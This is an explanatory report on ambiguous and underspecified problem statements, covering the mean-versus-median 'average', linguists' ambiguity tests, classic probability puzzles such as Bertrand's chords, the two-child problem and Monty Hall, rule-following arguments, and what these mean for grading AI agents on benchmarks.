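# Ambiguous Problem Statements: Why Solvers and Authors Read a Task Differently, and What Follows for Testing AI

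## What it means for a task to have several readings

An ambiguous problem statement is a task description that competent people can interpret in more than one way. Two people may make no mistakes and still reach different answers because they answered different questions. Such statements appear in exams, software requirements and mathematical puzzles. They also matter in artificial intelligence, where researchers measure systems largely by giving them written tasks and comparing the output with an answer fixed in advance. If the text permits two answers and the scoring accepts only one, a low score may be due to the text rather than the system.

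Linguists, philosophers and engineers use "ambiguous", "vague" and "underspecified" in overlapping senses. Adam Sennet opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) by remarking that "ambiguous" is itself ambiguous, since it can mean either doubtful or having several meanings. These terms need defining first, and a small example is enough for most of them.

### Author, solver and grader

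Every set task has an author who writes it, a solver who attempts it, and a grader that judges the attempt. The grader can be a person, a printed answer key or a computer program.

Suppose a website took 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 seconds to respond to five requests. An author lists these values and writes, "Report the average response time." One solver reports the mean, 20 seconds. Another reports the median, 3 seconds. Both answers are sound, but the second solver loses the mark because the answer key lists 20.

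This example involves three tasks. The intended task is the one the author had in mind, which was to compute the mean. The stated task is the one the text describes, and the graded task is the one the grader accepts answers to. In a good exam, all three are the same. Here the intended and graded tasks agree, but the stated task is wider, because the text allows answers that the author did not intend and the grader does not accept. If the author had instead wanted the median and copied the wrong spreadsheet cell into the answer key, the graded task would have differed from the intended one with no change to the text. A similar mismatch can arise when someone translates an informal mathematical question into a formal language.

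Researchers sometimes separate the three on purpose. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out multi-step work with software tools, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. One complete task asks for a precise line count of a file. Its ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file without saying what to produce. The grading followed the original intention in all seven versions, including requirements the agent could not read. When the constraints were unclear or absent, agents finished the work only 2.1 percentage points less often, but their rate of compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. The same agents had complied far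 more often when they could read the rules, so the drop comes more from the changes to the request than from the agents.

The solver who wrote 3 had grounds for not reading "average" as the mean, because official statistics use the word for both the mean and the median. Introductory statistics textbooks do tend to use it for the mean, as Kaplan, Fisher and Rogness (2009) acknowledge in *Lexical Ambiguity in Statistics*. But *Average household income, UK* (2026), from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), gives as its headline figure a median disposable income of £39,200 for the year to March 2025. For average weekly earnings, £753 in April 2026, ONS (2026) uses the mean, dividing total pay by the number of employees. ONS also has two separate earnings series, one that leads with the median and one that leads with the mean (ONS, 2017).

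Kaplan and her colleagues also asked students to define "average" in the first week of an elementary statistics course, before anyone had taught them the word. Of the 64 students whose definitions the researchers could classify, 25 wrote something like "typical" or "mediocre", 15 described the mean, 11 the median and 2 the mode (the most common value). Six seemed to think it was a sum. A few gave two definitions, so the groups overlap. These were beginners at one American university, so the results are weak evidence about experts, but textbook writers also know the problem. Kaplan and her colleagues quote one of them, Mario Triola, who advises that the word "should not be used when referring to a particular measure of center."

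Naming the measure helps, but the name may itself be ambiguous. "Median pay growth" could mean the growth in the median wage or the median of individual workers' pay growth. In a made-up example from ONS, the median wage in a small workforce rises from £450 to £475 a week, or 5.6%. But some people leave that workforce and others join, and among those who stay, the median individual rise is only about 1%. A hurried author can easily write a phrase that covers both quantities.

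### Varying the sentence

A reading of a task statement is one definite task that a person could reasonably take it to mean, given their background. A statement is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings, as "Report the average response time" does. A single word is usually enough to resolve the ambiguity.

If the request were changed to "Report the slow responses," it would be vague, because "slow" has one meaning with no sharp boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) illustrates the difference between vagueness and ambiguity with "tall", which refers to a single property even though there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. Vagueness causes no trouble when every case is far from the boundary. If the responses took 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 seconds, every sensible solver would report only the 90-second one. If they took 1, 2, 4, 7 and 90 seconds, solvers might disagree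 about the 7-second one, and the author would have to supply a threshold.

A word can have both defects at once. In an example from the same paper, "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even after an author settles on emotional harm, it is still unclear which cases qualify. An author who has chosen a meaning can easily believe the work is finished, but deciding which cases count is a separate step.

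The next case keeps the original sentence but changes what the author expects. Suppose the website gives up on a request after 90 seconds, and the author, who works with such logs every day, wants failed requests left out. The answer in the key is now 2.5. The mean and the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are both 2.5, so the earlier ambiguity is gone, but a solver who includes the 90 will still answer 20 or 3 and fail. This is a missing requirement, which means that the author expects something of the solution that the statement does not mention. Careful rereading will not help, because the information is not in the statement, and a solver who does not know about the cut-off has no particular reason to ask.

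A misstatement is different because the text is clear but sets the wrong task. For example, an author who wants the mean writes "Report the median response time" by mistake and puts the mean, 20, in the key. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, encountered the same problem while deleting information from complete tasks to see how AI agents would cope. Cutting the ages from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves "Find me all users", a complete request that agents will carry out correctly, but the original grader will reject their answer. The team labelled such results "new tasks" and discarded them, including 18 in one batch of 233 shortened tasks.

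A task can also contain a contested concept, which people understand but still disagree about, such as "fair" in "Report whether the response times are fair to users." Four users waited four seconds or less and one waited 90 seconds. A solver who thinks fairness requires similar waits will say no, while one who thinks it requires the same rule for everybody may say yes, if the site handled requests strictly in order of arrival. Each understands what the other means by "fair". The author can define the word in the task, which works for grading, but unlike replacing "average" with "mean", this settles a dispute by taking a side.

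Bach (1998), in *Ambiguity*, lists indexicality among the things people confuse with ambiguity. Indexical words such as "I", "here" and "today" have one meaning but refer to different things in different contexts. This matters for tasks that stay in use for a long time. "Report today's average response time" is a different task on Tuesday than it was on Monday, but an author who rereads it on the day of writing will notice nothing odd.

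This report uses "underspecified" as an umbrella term for any statement that, even with shared background, leaves open which of several tasks it sets. A misstatement usually does not qualify, since its text plainly sets one task. Other writers define the term differently. Pu and colleagues, for example, use "underspecification" only for requests that lack critical information, and "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several valid interpretations, each leading to a complete answer.

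### What the linguists' tests can settle

Linguists have long worked on a related question, whether a word that covers two kinds of case has two meanings or one meaning broad enough for both. Zwicky and Sadock's *Ambiguity tests and how to fail them*, a 1973 working paper that became a book chapter in 1975, collected the tests then in use for telling these apart. "They saw her duck" is ambiguous, because "her duck" can be a bird or a movement. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" leaves open whether the sister is older or younger than the speaker, but nobody thinks "sister" has two meanings. Zwicky and Sadock call this lack of specification. Others call it generality, and some linguists call it vagueness, which is an unfortunate term because the line between an older and a younger sister is clear.

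If a word has two meanings, a speaker should be able to assert one and deny the other in the same sentence without contradiction. Sennet gives two examples of this test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward but can be true of a riverside, so "bank" is ambiguous. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" cannot be true of anyone, so "aunt" is not ambiguous but general, with one meaning that covers aunts on both the mother's and the father's side.

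Another test for ambiguity is to apply a word once to two things and see whether the sentence sounds odd or like a joke. Colours can be light and feathers can be light, but "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds wrong because "light" has a different sense for each. English lets a speaker drop the repeated part of a sentence only if both occurrences have the same sense. So Zwicky and Sadock's example "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" can mean that both men bolted their food or that both threw it to the ground, but not that one did each, except as a joke. A word that is merely general can apply to two different kinds of thing at once without sounding odd.

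The two tests give different results for "dog". English speakers use the word for the species and also, more narrowly, for the male. "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" is not a contradiction, but "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness" is, so by the first test "dog" is ambiguous and "lion" is not. The second test can be applied to "I saw a dog, and so did Harold." If "dog" is ambiguous, the sentence should exclude the mixed understanding, on which one of them saw a male dog and the other saw a dog of unspecified sex. But any situation that fits the mixed understanding also fits the plain one, on which both saw a member of the species. No context can separate the two, so the result is "general" whether or not "dog" is ambiguous. Zwicky and Sadock say the test fails because one sense equals the other plus an extra feature. They call such pairs privative opposites.

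"Average" looks like another such pair. According to Triola, people sometimes use it for any measure of centre and sometimes for the mean in particular. A pedantic colleague might well say "That average isn't an average; it's a median", which points to ambiguity. But "Average household income and average weekly earnings both rose" sounds natural even when the first figure is a median and the second a mean, which points to generality. If the parallel with "dog" holds, the second sentence would sound natural even if "average" were ambiguous, so it doesn't rule ambiguity out.

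The tests have other problems. Sennet reports that "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds like a joke, but that the effect fades if one writes "still thought provoking although yellowed with age", so a test's result can depend on the conjunction. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* also records critics' claim that the tests fail for polysemy, where one word has several related senses. Many of the words that cause trouble in task statements are polysemous.

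An author or a grader can do without the verdict and ask only whether the text, together with everything the solver knows, narrows the job down to one. For example, "aunt" has a single meaning, but "Address the envelope to my aunt" still leaves the solver stuck if there are two of them.

### A working definition

A task statement is underspecified for a reader if its text, including any data printed with it, allows two or more readings given that reader's background. Background here means what the reader brings to the task, such as knowledge of a field's conventions or of the textbook chapter in which the exercise appears.

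For each reading r, let A(r) be the set of answers that are correct under r. The statement is harmlessly underspecified if A(r) is the same for every r in R(P, B). In the running example, R(P, B) contains a mean reading and a median reading, with A(mean) = {20} and A(median) = {3}, so the ambiguity is harmful. If we replace 90 with 5, the wording is just as ambiguous, but both sets become {3}, so neither reading puts a solver at a disadvantage.

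Under this definition, a task can have several right answers without having several readings. "Name a prime number above 100" has infinitely many correct answers but only one reading. It is not well-posed in the strict sense, which requires the statement to determine exactly one answer, but no solver will misunderstand it.

The readings a task has depend as much on the reader's background as on the text. "Average" may have one reading for a student whose course has covered only the mean, but it has at least two for an official who publishes both measures. An author should also ask whether the intended reading is among those a solver would consider. If the task is only ambiguous, it is, and the solver has some chance of picking it. If the author has misstated the task, it is not. If a requirement is missing, the answer depends on the reader. An engineer who knows about the 90-second cut-off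 may wonder whether to exclude failed requests, but a student who has never heard of it will not.

The definition of a reading depends on the word "reasonably", because with enough ingenuity a person can make any sentence mean anything. Sennet has the same difficulty in defining ambiguity, and refers to "legitimate" interpretations while admitting that the word is a cover term. One way around the problem is to observe what solvers do. Pu and colleagues ran AI agents several times on each of their shortened tasks and sorted the tasks by result. They called the missing information outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded and the runs ended in different states, and benign if the agents filled the gap and succeeded every time. They started with tasks that the agents could do, fully or in large part, when nothing was missing, so a failure is less likely to reflect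 inability. But the method only records how agents habitually read a task. If every agent computes a mean whenever it sees the word "average", a task whose expected answer is the mean, 20, will be classed as benign, even though a person who reported the median would have a legitimate complaint.

Requirements engineering, the part of software development that specifies what a system must do, has a similar distinction. In 2006, Francis Chantree and colleagues proposed calling an ambiguity innocuous if its readers all interpret the text the same way, and nocuous if they interpret it differently. On this view, ambiguity depends on both the text and its readers, much as R depends on B. The two distinctions can still give different results. If everyone in an office takes "average" to mean the mean, the ambiguity is innocuous there, though the sentence would cause harm once it reached an outsider.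 If half the office computes means and the other half medians, the ambiguity is nocuous, but nobody would notice it with the values 1 to 5, because their mean and median are both 3.

Which distinction is more useful depends on how the task will be used. When an exam question gives fixed numbers, only the answers for those numbers matter. Software has to handle new data every day, so two interpretations of a requirement that give the same results on today's data will eventually give different ones.

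### Hard problems, trick questions and wrong keys

A task can be hard even when it has only one reading. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians agreed about what it meant, but it took them more than 350 years to prove. People who fail at a task often blame its wording, sometimes when the wording is clear and the task is simply hard.

A trick question also has only one reading, but it sets up an expectation that misleads hasty solvers. Asked "How many of the five response times are longer than their mean?", they may guess about half. The answer is one, since only the 90 exceeds the mean of 20. A solver who got this wrong can reread the question and see the mistake. The solver who reported a median of 3 can reread "Report the average response time" without finding a mistake, because "average" can mean the median.

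A wrong answer key is an error in the grading, not in the task's text. For example, an author writes "Report the mean response time", divides by four instead of five, and enters 25 as the answer. To anyone else, this looks the same as a misstatement, because in both cases the text leads to one answer and the key holds another. Only the author's intention distinguishes them. If the author meant what the text says, the key has to be corrected; otherwise, the text does.

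These distinctions have practical consequences in AI because the field relies heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A solver can seldom appeal to a human grader. In coding benchmarks, the solver submits a program, and hidden tests often grade it. These tests are programs the solver never sees, and they run the submission and check what it does. Pu and colleagues used SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software. Some of its tests must change from failing to passing once the fault is fixed, and others must keep passing so that the repair breaks nothing else. A task's author normally confirms that the tests accept the reference solution, which is the author's own answer and already makes every choice the task statement left open.

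Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the average of a list, and the one printed example gives 3 for the values 1 to 5. A program that computes the median also returns 3, so it matches the example. It then fails a hidden test on the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90, where the expected result is the mean, 20, and the program still returns 3.

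## Probability puzzles that leave out the procedure

Several famous probability puzzles are not well-posed, because they have no single answer until somebody specifies how the random event came about or how the person in the story learned of it. This ambiguity is harder to blame on everyday English than the ambiguity of "average", since the puzzles use exact numbers and terms that every textbook defines.

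Martin Gardner, who wrote a puzzle column for Scientific American, asked in *Probability and Ambiguity* (1959) for the chance that a stick broken at random into three pieces can form a triangle. The pieces can when none is longer than half the stick. The chance is 1/4 if the breaker marks two points independently and uniformly along the stick and cuts at both. But the breaker might instead snap the stick once, pick one of the two pieces at random and snap that. Gardner gave 1/6 for this procedure.

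Gardner's answer of 1/6 is an error, which he made while warning readers about unstated procedures. If the stick has length 1 and the shorter piece after the first break has length s, then s is uniform between 0 and 1/2. A triangle is possible only if the breaker picks the longer piece, and the second break must then fall within a stretch of length s out of the available 1 − s. The average of s/(1 − s) is 2 ln 2 − 1, about 0.386, and halving it, because the breaker picks the longer piece half the time, gives 0.193. Gardner used 1/3 instead of 0.386 because he read it off a diagram and treated all the points in a region as equally likely, which they are not under the procedure he had just described.

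### Random chords

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known puzzle of this kind in 1889. He asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If the circle has radius R, each side of the triangle lies R/2 from the centre. Chords closer to the centre are longer, so the answer is the probability that a random chord passes within R/2 of the centre.

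There are at least three ways to choose the chord:

- **By its endpoints.** Pick two points independently and uniformly around the circumference and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on one of the points. The chord is longer than a side exactly when the other point falls on the arc between the two remaining corners. That arc is a third of the circumference, so the chance is 1/3.
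- **By a point on a radius.** Pick a direction from the centre, then a point uniformly along the radius in that direction, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is long enough when the point lies on the inner half of the radius, so the chance is 1/2.
- **By its midpoint.** Pick a point uniformly over the area inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its middle. The favourable points fill a disc of radius R/2, with area πR²/4 out of πR², so the chance is 1/4.

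Each method chooses a different quantity uniformly. A ring near the edge of the circle has more area than a ring of the same width near the centre, so picking midpoints by area produces more short chords than picking distances along a radius. Gardner went through the same three derivations and concluded that each answer is correct for its own procedure, and that the problem has no answer until someone specifies the procedure. People drawing chords by hand seem to follow none of the three. Gardner reported an unpublished test by the psychologist Oliver Lacey in which the chance that a subject would draw a chord longer than the triangle's side was much greater than 1/2.

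The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought the problem did have one answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) imagined tossing a long straw onto a circle. Bertrand did not specify the circle's size, its position, or the direction from which an observer views it. Jaynes reasoned that if the problem has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on any of these details.

Let f be the probability density, per unit of area, for the chord's midpoint. Since the viewing direction makes no difference, f depends only on the distance r from the centre. To test the effect of size, Jaynes drew a smaller circle inside the original, with the same centre. Any straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one and has the same midpoint in both, so the two densities must be proportional inside the small circle. If size makes no difference, they must also have the same shape after rescaling.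 Only densities of the form f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q), where q is a positive constant, satisfy both conditions, and they give a long chord a probability of (1/2)^q. The radius method has q = 1 and the midpoint method has q = 2. The endpoint method is ruled out because its density does not have this form. If straws crossed one circle as that method describes, they would not cross a smaller circle inside it in the same way.

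The requirement about position determines q. If the circle moves sideways by a distance b, the same straw has a new midpoint, at a distance |r − b cos θ| from the new centre, where θ is the angle between the shift and the line from the old centre to the old midpoint. Observers of the two circles have the same information, so Jaynes required them to give every set of straws the same probability. They do so only if q = 1, and the chance is therefore 1/2. Jaynes remarked that the requirements about size and position could have conflicted, which would have left the problem with no solution.

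Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the predicted distribution. Jaynes accepted the usual view, that the problem is ill-posed, as one valid interpretation. He also admitted that a precise enough machine could toss straws to give any distribution, but his prediction was for someone with too little skill to aim at the circle.

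Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, accepts the calculation but argues that choosing to toss straws had already decided the result. When the circle moves under a tossed straw, the line stays where it is and the chord's midpoint changes. If the experimenter instead throws a dart with a straw pivoting on it, and turns the straw until the dart marks the middle of a chord, moving the circle changes the chord but not its midpoint. For the circle's position to make no difference, f must then be constant over the disc, which gives q = 2 and a probability of 1/4. Drory also gets 1/3 from the same symmetries, using a spinner that picks a point on the circumference and then a direction from that point.

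The answer 1/3 also has experimental support. Drory stood a thin pointed stick upright on a randomly chosen point of the circumference and let it fall. In 700 attempts it fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords, or 33.9%, were longer than the side of the triangle. If the chance were 1/2, about 181 would have been longer, a difference too large to attribute to luck.

A defender of Jaynes could answer that Drory has to know where the circle is before standing a stick on the circle's edge, while someone tossing straws carelessly does not. That is a good reason to answer 1/2 for straws tossed from far away, but Bertrand did not ask about straws. Drory notes that Nicholas Shackel had already made this objection to Jaynes.

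Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference* (2007), distinguishes two strategies for resolving the paradox. One is to separate Bertrand's question into several problems, each with its own answer. The other, which Jaynes followed, is to show that it is a single well-posed problem. Shackel thinks neither has succeeded, because the puzzle was meant to test the principle of indifference, by which alternatives deserve equal probabilities when nobody knows a reason to favour one of them. The principle is supposed to assign those probabilities by itself, and it doesn't if somebody must first supply a procedure. The philosophical dispute therefore remains, even though Jaynes and Drory would calculate the same chance for any fully described procedure.

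### One boy out of two children

In other puzzles, somebody reports on a random event that has already happened, and the puzzle leaves out the procedure that produced the report. In May 1959 Gardner told readers that Mr Smith has two children, at least one of them a boy, and asked for the chance that both are boys. If boys and girls are equally likely and births are independent, four families are equally likely, listing the elder child first: boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy and girl-girl. The report rules out girl-girl. One of the remaining three has two boys, so Gardner's answer was 1/3.

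Many readers objected, and in the October column Gardner agreed that the answer depends on how anyone came to know that "at least one is a boy". Suppose that a family with two boys would lead to this report with probability s, and a family with one of each with probability t. A family with two girls never would. By Bayes' rule, the chance of two boys given the report is

(1/4)s / [(1/4)s + (1/2)t] = s / (s + 2t).

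Gardner described two procedures. In the first, somebody picks a family at random from all two-child families with at least one boy. The report is then certain whether the family has two boys or a boy and a girl, so s = t = 1 and the answer is 1/3. In the second, somebody picks a family at random from all two-child families, and an informant chooses one of the children at random and says "At least one is a boy" or "At least one is a girl" to match that child's sex. A family with two boys still always leads to the report about a boy, so s = 1, but a mixed family leads to it only half the time, so t = 1/2 and the answer is 1/2.

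Other procedures give other answers. Khovanova (2011), in *Martin Gardner's Mistake*, imagines a father who likes to boast about his sons. He would say "I have two boys" if he had two, so if he says only "At least one of them is a boy", the chance that both are boys is 0. Another father prefers not to mention his sons and would talk about a daughter if he had one. If he says the same sentence, both children are certainly boys. Intermediate values of s and t can produce any other probability.

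Bar-Hillel and Falk concluded in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities* (1982) that a model of such a problem has to include the experiment that produced the information as well as the information itself. In *Conditional Probabilities* (1986), a later paper for teachers, Falk pointed out that two procedures can establish the same fact and still call for different probabilities. Falk had recently come across a real case of a woman expecting twins. Two boys, two girls and one of each were equally likely beforehand, and a test on cells from one randomly chosen amnion (the sac around a fetus) showed a boy. A pregnancy with two boys gives that result twice as often as a mixed one, so the chance of two boys was 2/3. If the laboratory had instead used a test that detects whether either twin is male, a positive result would also have told the parents that at least one twin was a boy,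 but the chance of two boys would have been 1/2.

The puzzle came back in 2010, when Gary Foshee told a gathering of Gardner's admirers, "I have two children. One is a boy born on a Tuesday," and asked for the probability that both were boys. A widely published solution gives 13/27. Sex and weekday together make 14 equally likely kinds of child, and so 196 equally likely kinds of two-child family. Of these, 27 include a boy born on a Tuesday, and 13 of the 27 have two boys. Khovanova shows that this answer is correct if a questioner picks a father of two at random, asks "Do you have a son born on a Tuesday?" and hears a truthful yes. But if the father picks one of his children by tossing a coin and then states that child's sex and day of birth, the answer is 1/2. If only fathers with at least one son take part, and each states the day a son was born, choosing a son at random if he has two,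 the answer is 1/3.

Khovanova also argues against people who insist on 13/27 whatever the procedure. By their reasoning, the answer would be 13/27 whichever day the boy was born. So it should still be 13/27 if the father mumbles the day and the listener misses it, and presumably also if he doesn't mention the day at all. But then "I have a son" should lead to 13/27 as well. The number also depends on the length of the week, and with d days it would be (2d − 1)/(4d − 1).

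### What the game-show host would have done

In the Monty Hall problem, you are on a game show with a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers you door 2 instead. Should you switch? The columnist Marilyn vos Savant said yes in 1990, and the standard answer is that switching wins with probability 2/3.

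This answer depends on some assumptions about the host. *The Three Doors Problem...-s* (2010) describes it as universally agreed that the host knows where the car is and always opens a door with a goat. The answer also requires the host to open a door and offer the switch every time. These assumptions still don't always determine which door the host opens. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others. Let q be the probability that the host opens door 3 when there is a choice.

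The car is equally likely to be behind each door. The chance that it is behind door 1 and the host opens door 3 is q/3. The chance that it is behind door 2 and the host opens door 3 is 1/3, and if it is behind door 3, the host never opens that door. Once door 3 is open, switching therefore wins with probability

(1/3) / (1/3 + q/3) = 1/(1 + q).

If the host tosses a fair coin, q = 1/2 and switching wins with the familiar probability of 2/3. As *Monty Hall problem revisited once more* (2018) explains, following the mathematician Leonard Gillman, a host with q = 0 opens door 3 only when forced to, so if the host opens it, the car is behind door 2 and switching is certain to win. If q = 1, the host opens door 3 whenever possible, and switching wins half the time.

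This gap doesn't change the answer to "Should you switch?", because the chance of winning by switching, 1/(1 + q), is never below 1/2. It does affect the answer to "What is your chance of winning if you switch?" *The Three Doors Problem...-s* also distinguishes the chance that a policy of always switching wins, judged before the host opens a door, from the chance that switching wins once you have seen which door is open. The policy wins whenever your original pick was wrong, so its chance is 2/3 for every q. The two chances are equal at every opened door only if q = 1/2.

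Now suppose the host has forgotten where the car is and opens one of the other two doors at random. It happens to be door 3, with a goat behind it. You see exactly what you saw before, but this host opens door 3 half the time whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2. What you have seen therefore favours neither door, and switching wins with probability 1/2. *Understanding the Monty Hall Problem Through a Quantum Measurement Analogy* (2025) gives a general formula for N doors and m prizes. After a random host has opened k doors and revealed r prizes, switching and staying each win with probability (m − r)/(N − k), which here is (1 − 0)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. If the host offers the switch only to people who have already picked the car, switching loses every time.

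An author can prevent this by writing the host's behaviour into the puzzle. Gardner did so in the same October 1959 column, in a problem with the same structure. A governor pardons one of three condemned prisoners, and prisoner A asks the warden to name one of the others who will die. A adds that if A is the one pardoned, the warden should toss a coin to decide which name to give. That instruction fixes q at 1/2, so A's chance of a pardon stays at 1/3, and the chance for the other unnamed prisoner rises to 2/3.

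### When spelling out the question does not help

Hidden ambiguity does not explain every dispute about probability. To check whether it explains a particular one, a researcher can write out each reading in full, including its procedure, and ask both sides to answer all of them. Ambiguity explains the dispute only if the two sides then agree. If they still give different answers to the same fully stated question, somebody has made a mistake or the disagreement is about something else.

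Ambiguous wording does not explain every wrong answer, because people also make mistakes on puzzles that state their procedure. Falk describes a hat holding three cards: one blue on both sides, one green on both sides, and one blue on one side and green on the other. Somebody draws a card blindly, puts it on the table as it comes out, and it shows blue. Most people say that the chance of blue on the hidden side is 1/2, because two cards could be the one on the table. But the visible face is equally likely to be any of the three blue faces, and two of those have blue on the other side, so the answer is 2/3. Bar-Hillel (2010), in *A Commentary on Mel Rutherford's 'On the Use and Misuse'*, makes a similar point about the two-child puzzle. Small changes of wording can change its correct answer, but people's answers are systematically wrong even for versions with only one correct answer.

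The Sleeping Beauty problem is a harder case. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say 1/2 and "thirders" say 1/3. Unlike Bertrand, or Gardner in his early version, the author has stated the whole procedure.

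Berry Groisman argued in 2008 that the Sleeping Beauty problem is ambiguous and that its two answers, 1/2 and 1/3, answer different questions. In his analogy, a machine repeatedly tosses a fair coin, adding one green ball to a box after each heads and two red balls after each tails. The chance that the machine adds a green ball on a given toss is 1/2. But after 1,000 tosses the box holds about 500 green balls and 1,000 red ones, so the chance of drawing a green ball is about 1/3. On Groisman's view, "heads" as the result of a toss and "heads" as something Beauty finds on waking are different propositions, so she can believe the first to degree 1/2 and the second to degree 1/3 without contradiction.

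He is right about the arithmetic, and halfers and thirders can agree on both the arithmetic and the bets. If Beauty bets on heads every time she wakes, she breaks even at odds that correspond to a probability of 1/3, because she loses twice when the coin lands tails. If she bets once per experiment, the break-even probability is 1/2. This may end the argument between people who reached their answers by counting different things.

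It does not end the argument between the philosophers Adam Elga and David Lewis, who had debated the problem in 2000 and 2001. Both were asking how confident Beauty should be that this particular toss landed heads, just after she wakes and before anyone tells her the day. Elga argued for 1/3. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think it was Monday rather than Tuesday, so she should consider the two days equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, since the experimenters could just as well wait until Monday night to toss the coin. Heads-and-Monday, tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday are therefore equally likely, and heads gets 1/3.

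Lewis replied that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking gives her no new evidence about the coin and her confidence in heads should stay at 1/2. That leaves 1/4 each for tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday. If she then learns that it is Monday, that confidence should rise to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. Lewis accepted this even for a coin the experimenters have not yet tossed.

Elga and Lewis disagree about what counts as evidence. If Beauty knows that it is Monday and that the experimenters will toss a fair coin that night, Elga says she should give heads a probability of 1/2 and Lewis says 2/3. A defender of Groisman might say that "confidence" is the ambiguous word, but then Elga and Lewis would have to agree that it has two senses and that each of them is right about one, and neither argued for that.

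## Why wording and examples leave several tasks open, and why authors do not notice

Bertrand and Gardner could have made their puzzles well-posed by stating a procedure. An author can make a task clearer by adding words or examples, but neither will exclude every other reading. Philosophers have argued this even for rules as simple as addition. In practice, people share enough habits to ignore nearly all of the alternatives. But some reasonable ones often remain, and psychologists have found that a person who knows what a message is supposed to mean has trouble noticing them.

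### Examples fit more than one rule

Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide its inside into regions. With one, two, three, four and five points, the maximum number of regions is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With six points it is 31, although continuing the doubling would give 32.

The count starts at one region, and each line and each crossing of two lines adds one more. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n, 2) lines between n points, and every set of four points produces one crossing, so there are C(n, 4) crossings if no three lines meet at the same spot. The total is 1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4), which is 1 + 10 + 5 = 16 for five points and 1 + 15 + 15 = 31 for six. Leo Moser pointed to this sequence in 1949 as a warning against generalising from a few cases.

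An author who prints "1, 2, 4, 8, 16" and asks for the next number probably has 32 in the answer key, but the five numbers don't exclude 31, or anything else. Take the formula

2^(n−1) + c(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5).

The second term is zero for n from 1 to 5, so the first five numbers are the same whatever c is. The sixth is 32 + 120c, which is 31 if c = −1/120 and 42 if c = 1/12, and some value of c will produce any other number. Listing more numbers in the problem doesn't settle the next one, because a longer formula of the same kind can fit them all.

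The author could instead state the rule in words, but Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) argues, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, that words have the same problem. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke invents a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the person has always meant quus by "plus", and so ought to say 5. Every sum the person has done fits both functions. Replying that adding means counting two heaps together doesn't help, because the sceptic can raise the same doubt about "counting".

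A natural answer is that the person meant plus because they would have said 125 if asked. Boghossian's *The Rule-Following Considerations* sets out two objections that Kripke raised to this. The first is that there are infinitely many correct sums, including sums of numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and nobody is disposed to answer those. The second is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit still means plus, even though they get the sum wrong. Philosophers still defend versions of this dispositional answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* treats it as one of the two most widely discussed direct replies to the sceptic. The other is non-reductionism, which holds that meaning plus is a basic fact that needs no explanation in other terms.

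Nelson Goodman had found a similar difficulty in learning from evidence. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before 2050 and is green, or is not examined before 2050 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same observations, but they imply different colours for an emerald first dug up in 2051. The date in its definition is a weak reason to dismiss "grue", because people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a date to define "green".

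Goodman concluded, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), that learning by induction requires a distinction between "projectible and non-projectible predicates", meaning those that people can properly extend to new cases and those they can't. He thought "green" was projectible because people had used it in so many earlier predictions, which is a fact about the history of a language that no one could learn by examining emeralds.

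### What shared practice settles

Nobody computes quus when asked to add, and the usual explanation is that people who learned arithmetic continue in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes a version of this reply, in which we can say that a person means green by "green" if their use of the word agrees with ours. Meaning then depends on a community whose members respond alike. A pupil who answers 5 to 68 + 57 does not respond as that community does, and a teacher can mark the answer wrong without having anticipated it.

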